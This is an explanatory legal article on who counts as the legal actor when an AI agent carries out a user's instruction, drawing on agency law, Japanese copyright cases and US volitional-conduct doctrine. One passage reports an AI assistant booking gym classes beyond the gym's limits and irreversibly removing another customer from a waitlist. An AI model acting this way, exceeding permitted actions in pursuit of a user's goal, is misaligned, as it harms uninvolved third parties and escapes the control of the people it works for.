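# Who legally counts as the actor when an AI agent carries out a user's instruction

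## What does it mean to be the actor in law?

The actor in law is the person whom the law treats as having done an act, whoever or whatever physically did it. A court has to connect a harm to a person before it can order anyone to pay or to stop. Identifying the actor is usually easy, because one person plainly did the act. It is harder when one person gives an order and a machine that belongs to someone else carries it out.

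AI agents have made this an everyday problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps itself. The AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, has a similar definition. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill covers programs that plan, act and use tools to finish a task, "rather than just responding to a single prompt".

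Suppose a user types "get me two tickets for Saturday's show for under $100" to an AI agent. The agent finds the show, picks two seats on a ticket seller's site, logs in with the user's account and pays with the user's saved card. A few minutes later, the tickets arrive by e-mail. Even though nothing has gone wrong, it is unclear who bought them, because the user never saw the site and the company whose software made the purchase didn't know about the show.

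The purchase involves three parties: a developer, which trained the model; a deployer, which built the model into an agent and offers or operates it; and the user, who gave the instruction. One company may be both developer and deployer. According to Srinivasan (2026), current debate on AI liability assumes this chain, with liability falling on one or more of its members. Real chains can be longer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds the cloud provider that hosts the model, and describes the awkward case of a business that builds its agent on an open model that anyone can download.

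### From the instruction to the effect

The user's sentence sets a result and a limit but leaves other details open, such as whether the $100 is for each ticket or for both, whether it includes booking fees, and whether the matinee counts. The deployer has usually also supplied instructions, which the user does not see, about what the agent may do and when it must ask.

The agent then breaks the request into subgoals, runs tools, checks the results and revises the subgoals, possibly many times (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). Yao describes the human as controlling the "what" and the agent as controlling the "how". When a chatbot drafts an e-mail, the user still decides whether to send it, but the ticket agent may finish the whole purchase without the user making a similar decision. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI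 Systems?*, that an agent in a larger system may spread one task over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided which part.

Every step also happens on somebody's equipment. The model may run on the developer's servers or a cloud provider's, and the browser may run on the deployer's servers or the user's laptop. The login and the card belong to the user. The seller's system has to accept the order. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, find this reassuring because an agent cannot buy anything unless the selling business cooperates.

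That is true of an ordinary purchase, but less true when the seller's system has a flaw. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber-security agency, issued a notice about an AI assistant that had reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. AUSCERT (2026) identifies the user as an Australian technology professional, the agent platform as OpenClaw, and the model as Anthropic's Claude. OpenClaw is open-source software that people commonly run themselves, so its users may also be doing part of the deployer's job.

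For the tickets, control divides roughly like this:

| Step | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Words the request, sets the price limit, connects accounts | Writes the standing instructions and the permission settings | Trains the model in how to read vague requests |
| Choice of steps | Little, unless the product asks for approval | Decides which tools the agent has and when it must stop and ask | Shapes the model's habits, including its taste for shortcuts |
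| Execution | Supplies the login and the card, sometimes the computer | Runs the browser software, keeps the logs, can halt the agent | Runs the model, if it offers the model as a service |
| Effect on others | Can try to cancel or return the tickets | Can try to reverse the order, can suspend the account | Can retrain the model, but only for later cases |

### Why the software cannot be the defendant

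A court can give judgment only against a legal person, such as a human being, a company or a public body. An AI agent is not a legal person, and it owns nothing from which to pay damages. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an expert group whose statements on English law are influential but not binding. In 2026 it concluded that an AI cannot be liable and that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Vicarious liability is liability without fault for a wrong committed by another legal person.

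A Canadian tribunal had reached the same conclusion in a dispute over an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer. As Clayton Utz's *The Secret Agent* recounts, the tribunal held that chatbots are not separate legal entities, and the airline had to pay.

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, as well as in weather, plants and bodies of water. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises such laws as premature, counts at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted them by June 2026. Legislatures could instead grant AI personhood, as they did for companies. The Law Commission of England and Wales has said that they may increasingly consider this, but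 that it is "not clear presently" that any system is advanced enough, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. For now, defendants gain little by blaming the AI. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The word "agent" is misleading here because an agent in law must be a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a definition of agency as a capacity "in one person to create legal relations" between another person, the principal, and third parties. The standard American definition is in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that US judges often follow. Its opening section, printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), describes a relationship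 between persons that is fiduciary, meaning it carries a duty of loyalty. The principal must show assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must consent to do so.

Software fails this test because it is not a person and cannot consent. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, written when the Restatement was new, classes a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee was on a "frolic", a private errand outside the job. DeMott treats a program as an instrumentality, so in her view a malfunctioning program is never on a frolic, even when it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

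Unlike a fax machine, however, an AI agent can choose which shop to buy from, and DeMott had in mind programs that worked within fixed limits. Desai and Riedl write about agents built on language models, and they still reject the analogy with human agents. People build and launch the software, but the software doesn't agree to anything. It also doesn't fear penalties, which agency law relies on to keep human agents in line. If the user had sent an assistant who paid $110 for the tickets, a court would ask whether the assistant reasonably believed that the user wanted this. If not, the assistant might have to bear the cost personally. A court could read the software's log, but the software has no beliefs to assess and no money to cover the cost.

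Kolt (2026) finds agency law more useful for identifying problems, namely that the agent knows things the user does not, has discretion, and may not be loyal. But Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. The two articles differ less than they first appear to, because neither argument depends on the software being a legal agent. The deployer, as a company that can consent, could be the user's legal agent, but only if it has agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control. The first place to look for that agreement will usually be the deployer's terms of service.

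### Whose act, and what state of mind

Direct liability is liability for one's own act. Secondary liability is liability for helping, inducing or controlling another person's wrongful act, so someone else is always the actor. Profit alone does not create secondary liability. DeMott gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, a US libel case in which a sponsor had paid a website's operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for what the operator published, because the sponsor had no right to control the site.

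Whether an act is one's own is separate from what one must have known or intended. Intent means wanting a result or knowing that it is practically certain to follow. Negligence is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports the UK Taskforce's view that a careless user of AI will probably be liable for negligence, and that the developer of a general-purpose model mostly will not be when others use the model in unforeseeable ways. Strict liability requires neither intent nor negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful, which would leave claimants to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

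### What turns on the label

A court hearing a negligence claim does not have to decide who counts as the actor, because each party can be liable for its own carelessness. The user may have given a reckless instruction, the deployer may have left out a confirmation step, and the developer may have tested the agent too little.

Who counts as the actor matters when a rule forbids a specific act, such as copying a work, publishing a libel or entering a computer without authorization. Amazon's suit against Perplexity over a shopping agent involves the rule against unauthorized access. Copyright is the clearest case. Suppose the user also asks the agent to record a broadcast of Saturday's show and keep it for later.

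Anyone who makes an unlawful copy infringes copyright, even if they honestly believed the copying was allowed. Ignorance may reduce the damages, but it is no defence. A person who only helped is harder to hold liable, since contributory liability in the United States requires knowledge or intent. A deployer that has a million users and never looks at their requests would therefore have almost no factual defence if it counted as the copier, but may well win if it counted only as a helper. The claimant could still hold a helper vicariously liable by showing the control and profit that vicarious liability requires.

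Who counts as the actor can also decide whether the claimant gets an injunction, a court order to stop. Article 112 of Japan's Copyright Act entitles rightholders to an injunction against a person who infringes or is likely to infringe, and Japanese lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers someone who only assists. A claimant who wants to shut a service down therefore has good reason to argue that the service itself does the copying. Claimants have less need of that argument in the European Union, where a 2001 directive requires member states to make injunctions available against intermediaries whose services other people use to infringe, and in the United States, where courts can enjoin a contributory infringer.

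Identifying the actor may matter most for exemptions, because it can determine whether the same copy is lawful. Many countries allow an individual to copy a work for private use. If a court finds that the user recorded the broadcast, the copy may be lawful, and then the company has not helped with anything wrongful. If the court finds that the company recorded it, the copy is a commercial one made for a customer, and the exemption may not apply. In Japan, for example, the private-use exemption belongs to the person who makes the copy for their own use.

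English libel law had a version of this divide. In its draft statement, the UK Taskforce asked whether the creator of an AI system would be a "primary" publisher of what the system wrote or a "secondary" one, with statutory protection. According to Mishcon de Reya, the final text replaces this distinction with a test of whether a person participated in or authorised the publication. A company is more likely to meet that test if it reviews the output by hand or deploys the AI in order to publish to the public. The Taskforce evidently found the older labels hard to apply to text no human had written.

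### The command or the process

Courts have taken two approaches to these cases. Many Western courts start with the person who gave the command. The customer chose what to copy and when, and the machine would not have copied anything otherwise. On this view, a shop with a photocopier does not make its customers' copies. This approach also protects a business from liability for requests it never saw, though it can leave the injured party with thousands of small defendants instead of one large one.

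Japanese courts have often looked first to whoever runs the process. Under the "karaoke rule", they can treat a business as the actor because it manages an activity and profits from it. The operator chose the equipment, keeps it running and decides what it can do, while the customer only presses a button. Treating the operator as the actor gives the injured party one solvent defendant who can stop the activity. However, a company may be held liable for its customers' choices, and customers may lose the practical benefit of exemptions meant for them.

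AI agents make both approaches harder to apply. A person using a photocopier chooses the page, but a user who asks an agent to buy tickets chooses only the outcome. The command therefore accounts for less of what happens, and the process accounts for more because it includes choosing the seller and the seats. That process is split between the deployer, which runs the tools, and the developer, which shaped the model that selects among them, and neither had this particular purchase in mind.

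The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* collected the arguments over the Australian gym case. The security researcher Florian Roth emphasized the user's command, because the user had asked whether the agent could move him to first place when no legitimate feature did that. But the broadcaster ABC had reported that the first cancellation came before he asked for anything. Engadget's writer pointed to the companies that sell agents, which advertise them for exactly this kind of booking, and asked whether the man was supposed to rule out hacking when he requested a gym class. TechRadar's Graham Barlow blamed the gym's booking system.

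## When do Japanese courts treat the operator as the one who acted?

Japanese courts tend to treat the operator as the actor when it controls a step without which the customer's command would have no effect. They developed this approach in copyright cases, starting with a 1988 case about singing in bars. None of the four main Supreme Court judgments involved AI, but two concerned machines that carried out a customer's command automatically and remotely, much as an AI agent does.

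### Club Cat's Eye (1988)

The defendants in *Club Cat's Eye* jointly owned snack bars, which are small bars where hostesses entertain customers. They installed karaoke machines and tapes of songs whose copyrights a rights-management society held in trust. According to the translation of the judgment published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the staff ran the machine, gave customers a list of songs and a microphone, and encouraged them to sing in front of the other guests. Hostesses often sang too, alone or with a customer. The owners had no permission from the society, which claimed damages for infringement of its right to perform the songs in public.

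The owners were clearly performing when their hostesses sang, but it was harder to decide whether they were performing when a customer sang alone. On 15 March 1988 the Supreme Court held that they were, because the customers sang under the owners' management. Staff invited customers to sing and operated the machine, and the owners' tapes limited the choice of songs. The owners also used the singing to create an atmosphere that would attract more customers and raise profits. The court concluded that the customers' singing was equivalent to the owners' own under copyright law. The tape makers had already paid the copyright holders, but this did not change the result because the payment covered recording the songs, not singing them in a bar.

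Justice Masami Itoh agreed that the owners were liable but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. He accepted that the owners counted as performing the music when a hostess sang, whether alone or with a customer. But a customer singing alone had no employment contract with the bar and no duty to sing, and used the music of their own free will. He wrote that treating this as the bar's singing was "too fictional and unacceptable".

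Itoh would have relied on the tape instead. The owners played the recording to the public on their own machine, so they performed the music, no matter who sang along. But a transitional provision generally allowed anyone to play lawfully made recordings in public, except businesses such as cafés that had special equipment for customers to enjoy music. The majority seemed to think a karaoke machine was not such equipment. Itoh thought it was close enough, because nobody had foreseen how popular karaoke would become when the government drafted the exception.

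This gap in the law explains much of the majority's reasoning. In *規範的主体論の行方*, an article on the future of this line of cases, Ryu (劉, 2023) points out that the right to screen a work then covered only films, so rightholders could not object to the display of lyrics either. Itoh's solution would have helped composers but not lyricists. The customers were not liable, because the Copyright Act exempts people who perform without payment or profit. Rightholders could therefore win only if the court attributed the customers' singing to the bar, and Ryu calls the ruling that did so a desperate expedient. The legislature closed the gap in 1999 by repealing the provision on recordings. A bar that plays karaoke music now counts as performing it, so rightholders no longer need a court to attribute the singing to the bar.

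### Why lower courts adopted the rule

The Supreme Court explained why the owners of these particular bars were liable for damages, but it did not announce a general test. It also did not examine the injunction against the owners, because they had filed no grounds of appeal on that point. Lower courts nevertheless turned its two reasons into requirements, management and profit, which together became known as the karaoke rule.

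Tamura's commentary on the later music school case, *音楽教室における生徒の演奏の行為主体が音楽教室ではないとした最高裁判決について* (田村, 2023), explains why the rule was so useful. The Copyright Act lists infringing acts in detail, but it has no general civil provision on people who encourage or assist those acts. In 2020 the legislature added rules on websites and apps that link to pirated works, but left the rest unchanged. A rightholder can sue a helper under the ordinary law of joint torts, but the traditional reading of the Civil Code allows damages and hardly ever an injunction. The claim also fails if an exemption covers the customer's act.

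A court removes both obstacles when it treats the helper as the actor. Tamura points out that if an exemption protected the customer, the court has then made a lawful act unlawful.

Some judges were more open about granting injunctions against helpers. In *Hit One* (2003) and *Yoridorimidori* (2005), the Osaka District Court accepted that the defendants had not performed or copied anything themselves, but still granted injunctions under Article 112 of the Copyright Act. Other courts mostly did not follow this approach, and Ryu reports criticism that it has no clear basis in the text of the Act.

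Japanese courts also had an older doctrine, the "hands and feet" theory, for people who act through others. In 1960 the Nagoya High Court held that the owner of several cabarets was performing the music that its resident bands played. The bands usually chose the tunes, but they played on the owner's instructions and as part of its business plan, and the owner could overrule them. A karaoke bar's owner has no such authority over its customers. According to Ryu, the court in *Club Cat's Eye* lowered the required level of control from compulsion to management, and added profit as a factor to compensate for the weaker control.

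### From managing people to managing machines

Once managing the activity was enough to make the operator the actor, courts could look for that management in the equipment it provided as well as in its dealings with customers. In karaoke boxes, customers sing in private rooms and usually work the machine themselves, without a hostess encouraging them. Tokyo courts held in 1998 and 1999 that the operator was still the one performing, because it had installed the machines and decided which songs were available.

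In the *File Rogue* litigation, the courts applied the rule to the Internet. Users exchanged music files directly between their computers, while the company's central server helped them find one another. In 2003 the Tokyo District Court held that the company was itself transmitting the files, because it managed the exchange and profited from it. Ryu notes that the appeal court found the profit requirement satisfied even though the service was free, because more users would make the service more valuable for advertising or future fees. Few businesses would fail the requirement under that reasoning.

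Courts went further in cases where the users were copying for themselves. *MYUTA*, decided in 2007, concerned a service that let people move music from their own CDs to their mobile phones through the company's server. The Tokyo District Court held that the company was making the copies. Miyawaki's *著作権法上の行為主体*, written before the Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2011, sets out the court's reasons. The company owned and managed the server and had designed the software, which worked only with that server. Users would have found the transfer difficult to do alone. They chose the songs, but the court regarded this as merely the start of the process.

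In 2008 the Tokyo District Court held that an association operating coin-operated photocopiers was the infringer when visitors used them to copy maps. The machines were in Japan's Legal Affairs Bureaus, the offices that keep land records, where visitors could borrow privately published books of property maps. The association, which had installed the machines, was the infringer because it had let the public copy the maps and had profited from it. The court held the state jointly responsible because the state had allowed the association to install the machines, charged it for the space, and supervised the site without forbidding the copying.

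Judges disagreed. According to Tamura, decisions in favour of television recording and forwarding services became dominant for a time in the late 2000s. Two of these decisions reached the Supreme Court.

### Maneki TV and Rokuraku II (2011)

In *Maneki TV*, each customer owned a base station, a device with a television tuner that could transmit broadcasts over the Internet to one paired screen. The customer sent it to the company, which kept it at its office and connected it to an aerial and the Internet for a membership fee of ¥31,500 and a monthly fee of ¥5,040. When the customer chose a channel remotely, the base station converted the broadcast into digital data and sent it to the paired screen.

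The Intellectual Property High Court found no infringement because each base station could transmit to only one device and so, in its view, was not a server for transmission to the public. The Supreme Court overturned this decision on 18 January 2011. In WIPO's translation of the judgment, the person who performs an automatic transmission is the one who creates the condition in which the device can transmit on request. If broadcasts enter the device continuously, that is the person who inputs them. The court treated the company as that person, even though customers owned the base stations, because the company housed and managed them and had connected them to an aerial it managed.

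Who counted as the transmitter also decided whether the transmission was public. Anyone could sign up for the service, so to the company its customers were unspecified people, whom the Copyright Act counts as the public. If the court had treated each customer as the transmitter, the customer would have been sending a programme to himself rather than to the public.

Two days later the Supreme Court decided *Rokuraku II*, which involved copying. The company had made a hard-disk recorder that worked in pairs. A "parent" unit, with a television tuner, stayed where it could receive Japanese broadcasts, and the customer kept a "child" unit. From about March 2005 the company leased out the pair, or sold the child unit and leased only the parent. Customers paid ¥3,150 to register and between ¥6,825 and ¥8,925 a month. The system worked in four steps:

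1. The customer used the child unit to order the recording of a particular programme.
2. The order travelled over the Internet to the matching parent unit.
3. The parent unit, which was constantly receiving broadcasts from an aerial, automatically recorded the programme as digital data and sent the data to the child unit.
4. The customer played the recording on the child unit.

The broadcasters argued that the company was copying their programmes. The company replied that its customers were doing the copying and were allowed to do so for private use. The Intellectual Property High Court agreed with the company. It held that even if the parent units stood on premises that the company controlled, the company had only provided an environment that made copying easier.

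The Supreme Court disagreed. According to WIPO's translation, judges should identify the copier by considering factors such as what is copied, the method of copying, and the nature and extent of a party's involvement. The court held that a provider is the copier if it receives broadcasts through an aerial and feeds them into recorders, all under its own management and control. Such a provider does more than prepare the environment for copying, because it carries out the essential part. If it did not feed in the broadcasts at the time of copying, customers could not record anything even if they gave the command.

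The company had not yet lost. The Supreme Court sent the case back for findings on how the parent units were actually managed, which the lower court had not made because it thought the question irrelevant.

The fact that nothing would happen without the provider is not enough to make it the actor, since the same is true of the electricity company and the customer who gives the command. The argument is more convincing in *Rokuraku II* because the provider also supplied the programmes to be copied, through equipment it controlled while the copying took place. Suppose that the user of the ticket agent asks it to record Saturday's show. If the deployer receives the broadcast and records it on its own servers, the case is very close to *Rokuraku II*. If the agent runs on the user's laptop and records from the user's own subscription, the reasoning fits much less well even though the instruction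 is identical, because the deployer supplies neither the broadcast nor the machine.

#### Justice Kanetsuki's opinion

Justice Seishi Kanetsuki joined the judgment and added an opinion on the karaoke rule, which critics had said lacked a definite legal basis and had an unclear scope. He answered that the rule was nothing special, because a court interpreting "copying" and "performing" has to consider the social and economic aspects of those acts as well as the physical ones, without departing too far from the words' ordinary meaning. The relevant factors therefore depend on the type of act. Management and profit are often important, but they are not fixed requirements, and he thought the rule had wrongly "taken on a life of its own".

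Kanetsuki also thought that the lower court had given too much weight to the customer's command, even on a purely physical view of the process, because somebody also had to receive the broadcast and feed it into the recorder. He considered it unrealistic to regard the service as a collection of private acts, since the business existed because people living abroad would find it expensive and troublesome to keep their own machine in Japan. He was inclined to accept that the company profited from the copyrighted programmes, since its customers were really paying to record and watch television, but he thought its control over the parent units was enough to support his conclusion without this.

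#### How far the reasoning spread

Later courts used the new approach in cases that did not involve recorders. In 2016 the Intellectual Property High Court considered a live music bar where the performers chose what to play. The bar had a stage, amplifiers and a drum kit. It let performers use the venue for free and earned its money from the audience, who had to spend at least ¥1,000 on food and drink. The court held that the bar's owners were performing the music because they had carried out an "essential act" in making the performance happen.

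Tamura finds this hard to reconcile with a 2008 decision of the Osaka High Court about a restaurant called Desafinado. The High Court held the owner responsible for the staff's piano playing and for concerts the restaurant organised, but not for concerts organised by outsiders or for music at private parties. The performances at the live bar resembled the outsiders' concerts. Tamura argues that the bar's owners would probably have won if the court had required management. The phrase "essential act" allowed the court in the live bar case to hold them liable on the basis of less control than courts had required before.

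### The music school case (2022)

JASRAC, which collects royalties for many Japanese songwriters, announced that from 2018 it would charge music schools 2.5% of their lesson fees. A group of 251 school operators sued for a declaration that they owed nothing. In a lesson, the teacher may demonstrate a passage, and the student typically plays it, receives comments and plays it again. The court therefore had to decide who was performing each time.

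In 2020 the Tokyo District Court held that the music schools performed all the music played in their lessons, including what the students played, because the schools or their teachers selected the pieces, the students played under instruction, and the schools provided the classrooms and equipment. A performance infringes only if its purpose is to let the public hear it, and the court counted the students as the public. Ryu points out the odd result that a student at the piano was playing on behalf of the school while listening as a member of the public.

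The Intellectual Property High Court (2021) held that a music school is the performer when its teachers play, but not when its students do. Teachers play because their contracts with the school require it, and they do so under its management and control. Students have a right to instruction and a duty to pay for it, but no duty to play, and the school can encourage them but cannot force them. By choosing the music and providing the room and instruments, the school only prepares for a performance that the students give for themselves.

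JASRAC appealed about the students and the schools appealed about the teachers. The Supreme Court took up only the question of the students, so the ruling on teachers stood. On 24 October 2022 it decided unanimously for the schools. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking a declaratory judgment of non-existence of claims* (2022), the justices said that judges should consider the purpose and form of a performance and the nature and extent of the alleged actor's involvement in it. The students played the set pieces only as a means of learning. They could play without the teacher, whose accompaniment merely assisted them. Teachers chose the pieces and gave instructions, but the students still played voluntarily. The students' fees paid for teaching, not for the playing of the music.

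#### What separates the school from the bar

JASRAC essentially relied on the karaoke rule, arguing that the students played under the schools' strong management and that the schools made money from it. The Supreme Court answered only that the earlier cases concerned different facts, and did not explain which facts mattered.

Tamura and Ryu both observe that the degree of control cannot explain the difference between the music school case and *Club Cat's Eye*. A teacher usually decides which piece the student will play and which passages to repeat, whereas the customers in *Club Cat's Eye* chose songs from a list and sang them as they pleased. If management and profit were enough to make the operator the performer, the schools should have lost more clearly than the bar did.

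The Intellectual Property High Court distinguished karaoke from piano lessons because karaoke singing requires the room and the machine, whereas a piano student can have the same lesson at home. The difference is real and fits the emphasis in *Rokuraku II* on what the operator supplies. But many students use the school's piano, and Ryu doubts that the importance of the equipment does much to help a court decide who is acting.

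Tamura believes the purpose of the students' playing decided the case. The Supreme Court considered the other facts in light of that purpose, and so treated the selection of pieces, the instruction and the accompaniment as help with learning. He expects the same result for singing, guitar and dance classes, but perhaps not for a school that advertises that its students will learn to play a particular hit. The result might also differ for a recital organised by the school, since the students would then be playing partly for the school's benefit.

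Commentators disagree about how the purpose of a performance should affect who counts as the actor. A commentary by the judge who assisted the Supreme Court in the case distinguishes music played as a means from music played as an end. Students play in order to learn, while karaoke customers use the music for its own sake. Ryu objects that this reasoning gives an absurd result when students play at a demonstration lesson as a means of advertising the school, because it would make the school less likely to be the actor. Ryu would instead ask whose purpose the performance serves. If it serves the operator's, even slight involvement may be enough to make the operator the actor. If it serves the performer's own, the operator should be the actor only if it can compel the performance.

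Ryu's version gives a more sensible answer for the demonstration lesson, but it goes well beyond what the Supreme Court said. It also casts doubt on *Club Cat's Eye*, because people mostly sing karaoke for their own amusement. For AI agents, it would favour deployers, since users generally give instructions for their own purposes. But a deployer could not rely on it too heavily, because the students did all the playing themselves, while the user of an agent leaves the work to the software.

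### What scholars object to and what they defend

Miyawaki mainly objects that nobody has justified the step from strong control to weak control plus profit. A cabaret owner understandably answers for a band that has to follow orders, but it is much less clear why someone who earns money from people who are free to do as they like should be treated as having done what they did. In *Club Cat's Eye* the Supreme Court said only that this followed from the viewpoint of copyright law. Miyawaki accepts that most people in 1988 probably thought karaoke bars should pay, and that the court had few other ways to make them. He sees no such consensus about the network services to which courts later extended the rule.

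Miyawaki would nevertheless hold some operators liable as direct actors. It is clear who is physically singing when a person sings, but when a customer presses a button and a machine plays music, a court has to decide what pressing the button amounts to. Miyawaki compares pressing the button in a karaoke box to requesting a song from the house band, because the customer makes the request and the business provides the accompaniment through its machine.

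Miyawaki thinks copying is different because of how the legislature wrote the exemption for private use. The exemption belongs to the person who makes the copy, but a separate clause withdraws it from people who use automatic copying machines provided for the public. If the machine's owner were always the copier, these users would never have had the exemption and the clause would be pointless. Miyawaki concludes that the Act normally treats the person who operates a machine as the copier. A court might make an exception for a service much more complicated than the machines the legislature had in mind, but not when a single machine in one place does all the copying.

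For services like *File Rogue*, Miyawaki proposes holding the operator liable for failing to stop other people's infringements. The operator would be liable only if it could have stopped them, they were obviously unlawful, and its own earlier conduct had encouraged them. He argues that File Rogue met all of these conditions because its users could not exchange files without its server and hardly used the service for anything lawful. This approach would not turn lawful private copying into infringement.

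Tamura also worries about predictability. The karaoke rule had its faults, but under it judges knew to look for management and profit. The Supreme Court has now given them lists of factors but little guidance on how to weigh them. Most disputes about performances never reach a court, so the parties need to be able to predict what one would decide. Tamura also thinks that judges who use such an open test are making choices that belong to the legislature.

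His narrower alternative would drop the profit requirement and attribute an act to someone else only if that person directly controls the people who perform it. An injunction against someone who does not control the use would not solve the dispute, and a rightholder can already claim damages from someone who finances an infringement. For equipment and services, he would allow injunctions only if the customer's own act is unlawful, and then only if the product serves solely for infringement or the operator could easily remove the infringing use. Anything broader should require legislation. On this view, the Intellectual Property High Court was right in *Rokuraku II*, and the Supreme Court should have upheld its decision.

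To reconcile the existing judgments, Ryu argues that judges should use the approach from the music school case as the general rule. They would keep *Rokuraku II* for services that resemble a jukebox, where the business supplies both the content and the automatic machine. Officials who helped draft the Copyright Act gave the similar example of a shop that rents out recordings and also provides the machine for copying them. Such a shop does the copying even if the customer presses the button. Kanetsuki himself later agreed that the *Rokuraku II* service was comparable to a jukebox. If Ryu is right, *Rokuraku II* offers little support for holding a company liable when it supplies only a machine, like the association with the photocopiers.

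Ryu considers the karaoke rule obsolete in practice, since bars now infringe simply by playing the music. Tamura is more cautious, because only the Supreme Court's Grand Bench can overrule an earlier decision, and a smaller bench decided the music school case. *Club Cat's Eye* therefore remains a precedent for similar facts, and Tamura expects operators with the same degree of management to keep losing, even if courts describe the test differently.

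The rule also has defenders. Kanetsuki regarded it as ordinary legal interpretation, and Ryu cites the scholar Hisayoshi Yokoyama, who justifies the profit requirement as a way of giving authors a fair share of what businesses earn from their work. Tamura, who like Ryu criticises how courts have identified the actor, has some sympathy with that aim. He doubts the result of the music school case, because a school that teaches current hits will attract more students than one that teaches only music out of copyright. He would have preferred the schools to pay something and argue about the rate.

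### Dwango v. FC2: a test outside copyright

A 2025 patent case gives some indication of whether Japanese courts also look to the operator in other fields. Dwango, a Japanese company that runs a video platform, held patents on displaying viewers' comments across a video. Its American competitor FC2 offered a similar service to viewers in Japan from servers in the United States. According to Tsukada's *Japanese Supreme Court's key decisions on cross-border patent infringement for network-related inventions*, when a viewer opened an FC2 page, the viewer's device downloaded and installed a program, obtained the video and comments from FC2's server, and displayed them together.

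One of Dwango's patents covered a system made up of a server and users' devices. Japanese patent law gives the patent holder control over the "production" of an invention. This system came into being only when a viewer's device in Japan received FC2's files. The Intellectual Property High Court treated FC2, rather than the viewer, as the producer because FC2 had built the system by distributing the files. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld that decision on 3 March 2025.

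The Supreme Court of Japan reached a similar conclusion about a second patent, on the program itself. It held in *Case seeking injunction against patent infringement, etc* (2025) that sending the program from the American server to users' devices amounted to providing it through a telecommunications line, another act that the Patent Act reserves to the patent holder. The Japan Times (2025) reported that FC2 had to stop infringing and pay damages of ¥100 million in one case and ¥11 million in the other.

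The result is consistent with *Maneki TV* and *Rokuraku II*. Viewers started the process, and part of it took place on their own devices, but the court attributed the outcome to the company that had arranged it. However, the case is weak evidence of a general principle. FC2's main argument in the Supreme Court was that Japanese patents apply only in Japan and it had acted from abroad. The justices rejected this argument because the invention had its technical effect in Japan and the patent holder suffered the economic effect there. Tamura (田村, 2025), in *国外のサーバから送信され国内で受信される行為に対して日本の特許権の侵害を肯定した最高裁の二つの判決について*, adds that the justices ruled only on the facts of the case and did not adopt the general test that the Intellectual Property High Court had proposed.

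Dwango could also have alleged that someone was "using" its patented system, which is a separate form of infringement. It did not, and Tsukada suspects this was partly because several parties might be involved in the use. The judgments therefore do not decide who uses a system when a customer starts it and a company runs it.

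## How do courts elsewhere decide who made the copy?

Five courts in the United States, Singapore, Australia and the European Union have judged remote television recording services much like the one in *Rokuraku II*. In each service, a customer chose a programme from a list, and the company's equipment received the broadcast, stored it and delivered it over a network. Two courts held that the customer had made the copy. A third held that the company had made it, alone or together with the customer. The other two ruled against the company because of how it had transmitted the programmes.

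### Volitional conduct, from Netcom to Cablevision

American judges usually start with the volitional conduct requirement, under which someone is a direct infringer only if their own conduct directly caused the copying. It comes from the Northern District of California's *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (1995), a case about Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted passages from the works of the church's founder. He used a bulletin board run by Thomas Klemesrud, which connected to the Internet through Netcom, a large access provider. Software automatically copied each message from Klemesrud's computer to Netcom's, where it stayed for eleven days, and on to other servers around the world.

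The copyright owners sued all three. Judge Whyte rejected a literal reading of the Copyright Act, under which Netcom would have infringed because its computer held copies and direct infringement requires no intent. Netcom had only installed and maintained a system that forwarded everything it received, and he compared it to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. If Netcom was liable, he reasoned, so was the operator of every other server that had passed the message on. He accepted that copyright was a strict liability statute, but wrote that there should still be "some element of volition or causation". The owners had warned Netcom and it had done nothing, but he thought that could matter only to contributory infringement, where knowledge counts.

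Volition and causation are different ideas, and later courts have not always said which they meant. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit emphasized causation when it adopted the rule in *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004). It required a link to the copying close enough to conclude that the machine's owner had itself trespassed on the copyright owner's rights.

In 2006 the cable television company Cablevision announced a product whose whole purpose was to copy, whereas Netcom had no interest in copying any particular message. Cablevision's remote recorder split the signal in two and sent one stream to customers' televisions as usual. The other stream passed through temporary memory while a server checked whether any customer had asked to record the programme. If someone had, the system stored a separate copy on hard-disk space reserved for that customer, who could later play it with an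 ordinary remote control.

Film studios and television networks sued Cablevision only for direct infringement, and Cablevision agreed not to rely on fair use, the American defence for uses that a court considers fair. The dispute over the recordings therefore came down to who had made them. The trial judge said Cablevision had, because it owned and maintained the equipment, chose the channels and had a continuing relationship with its customers.

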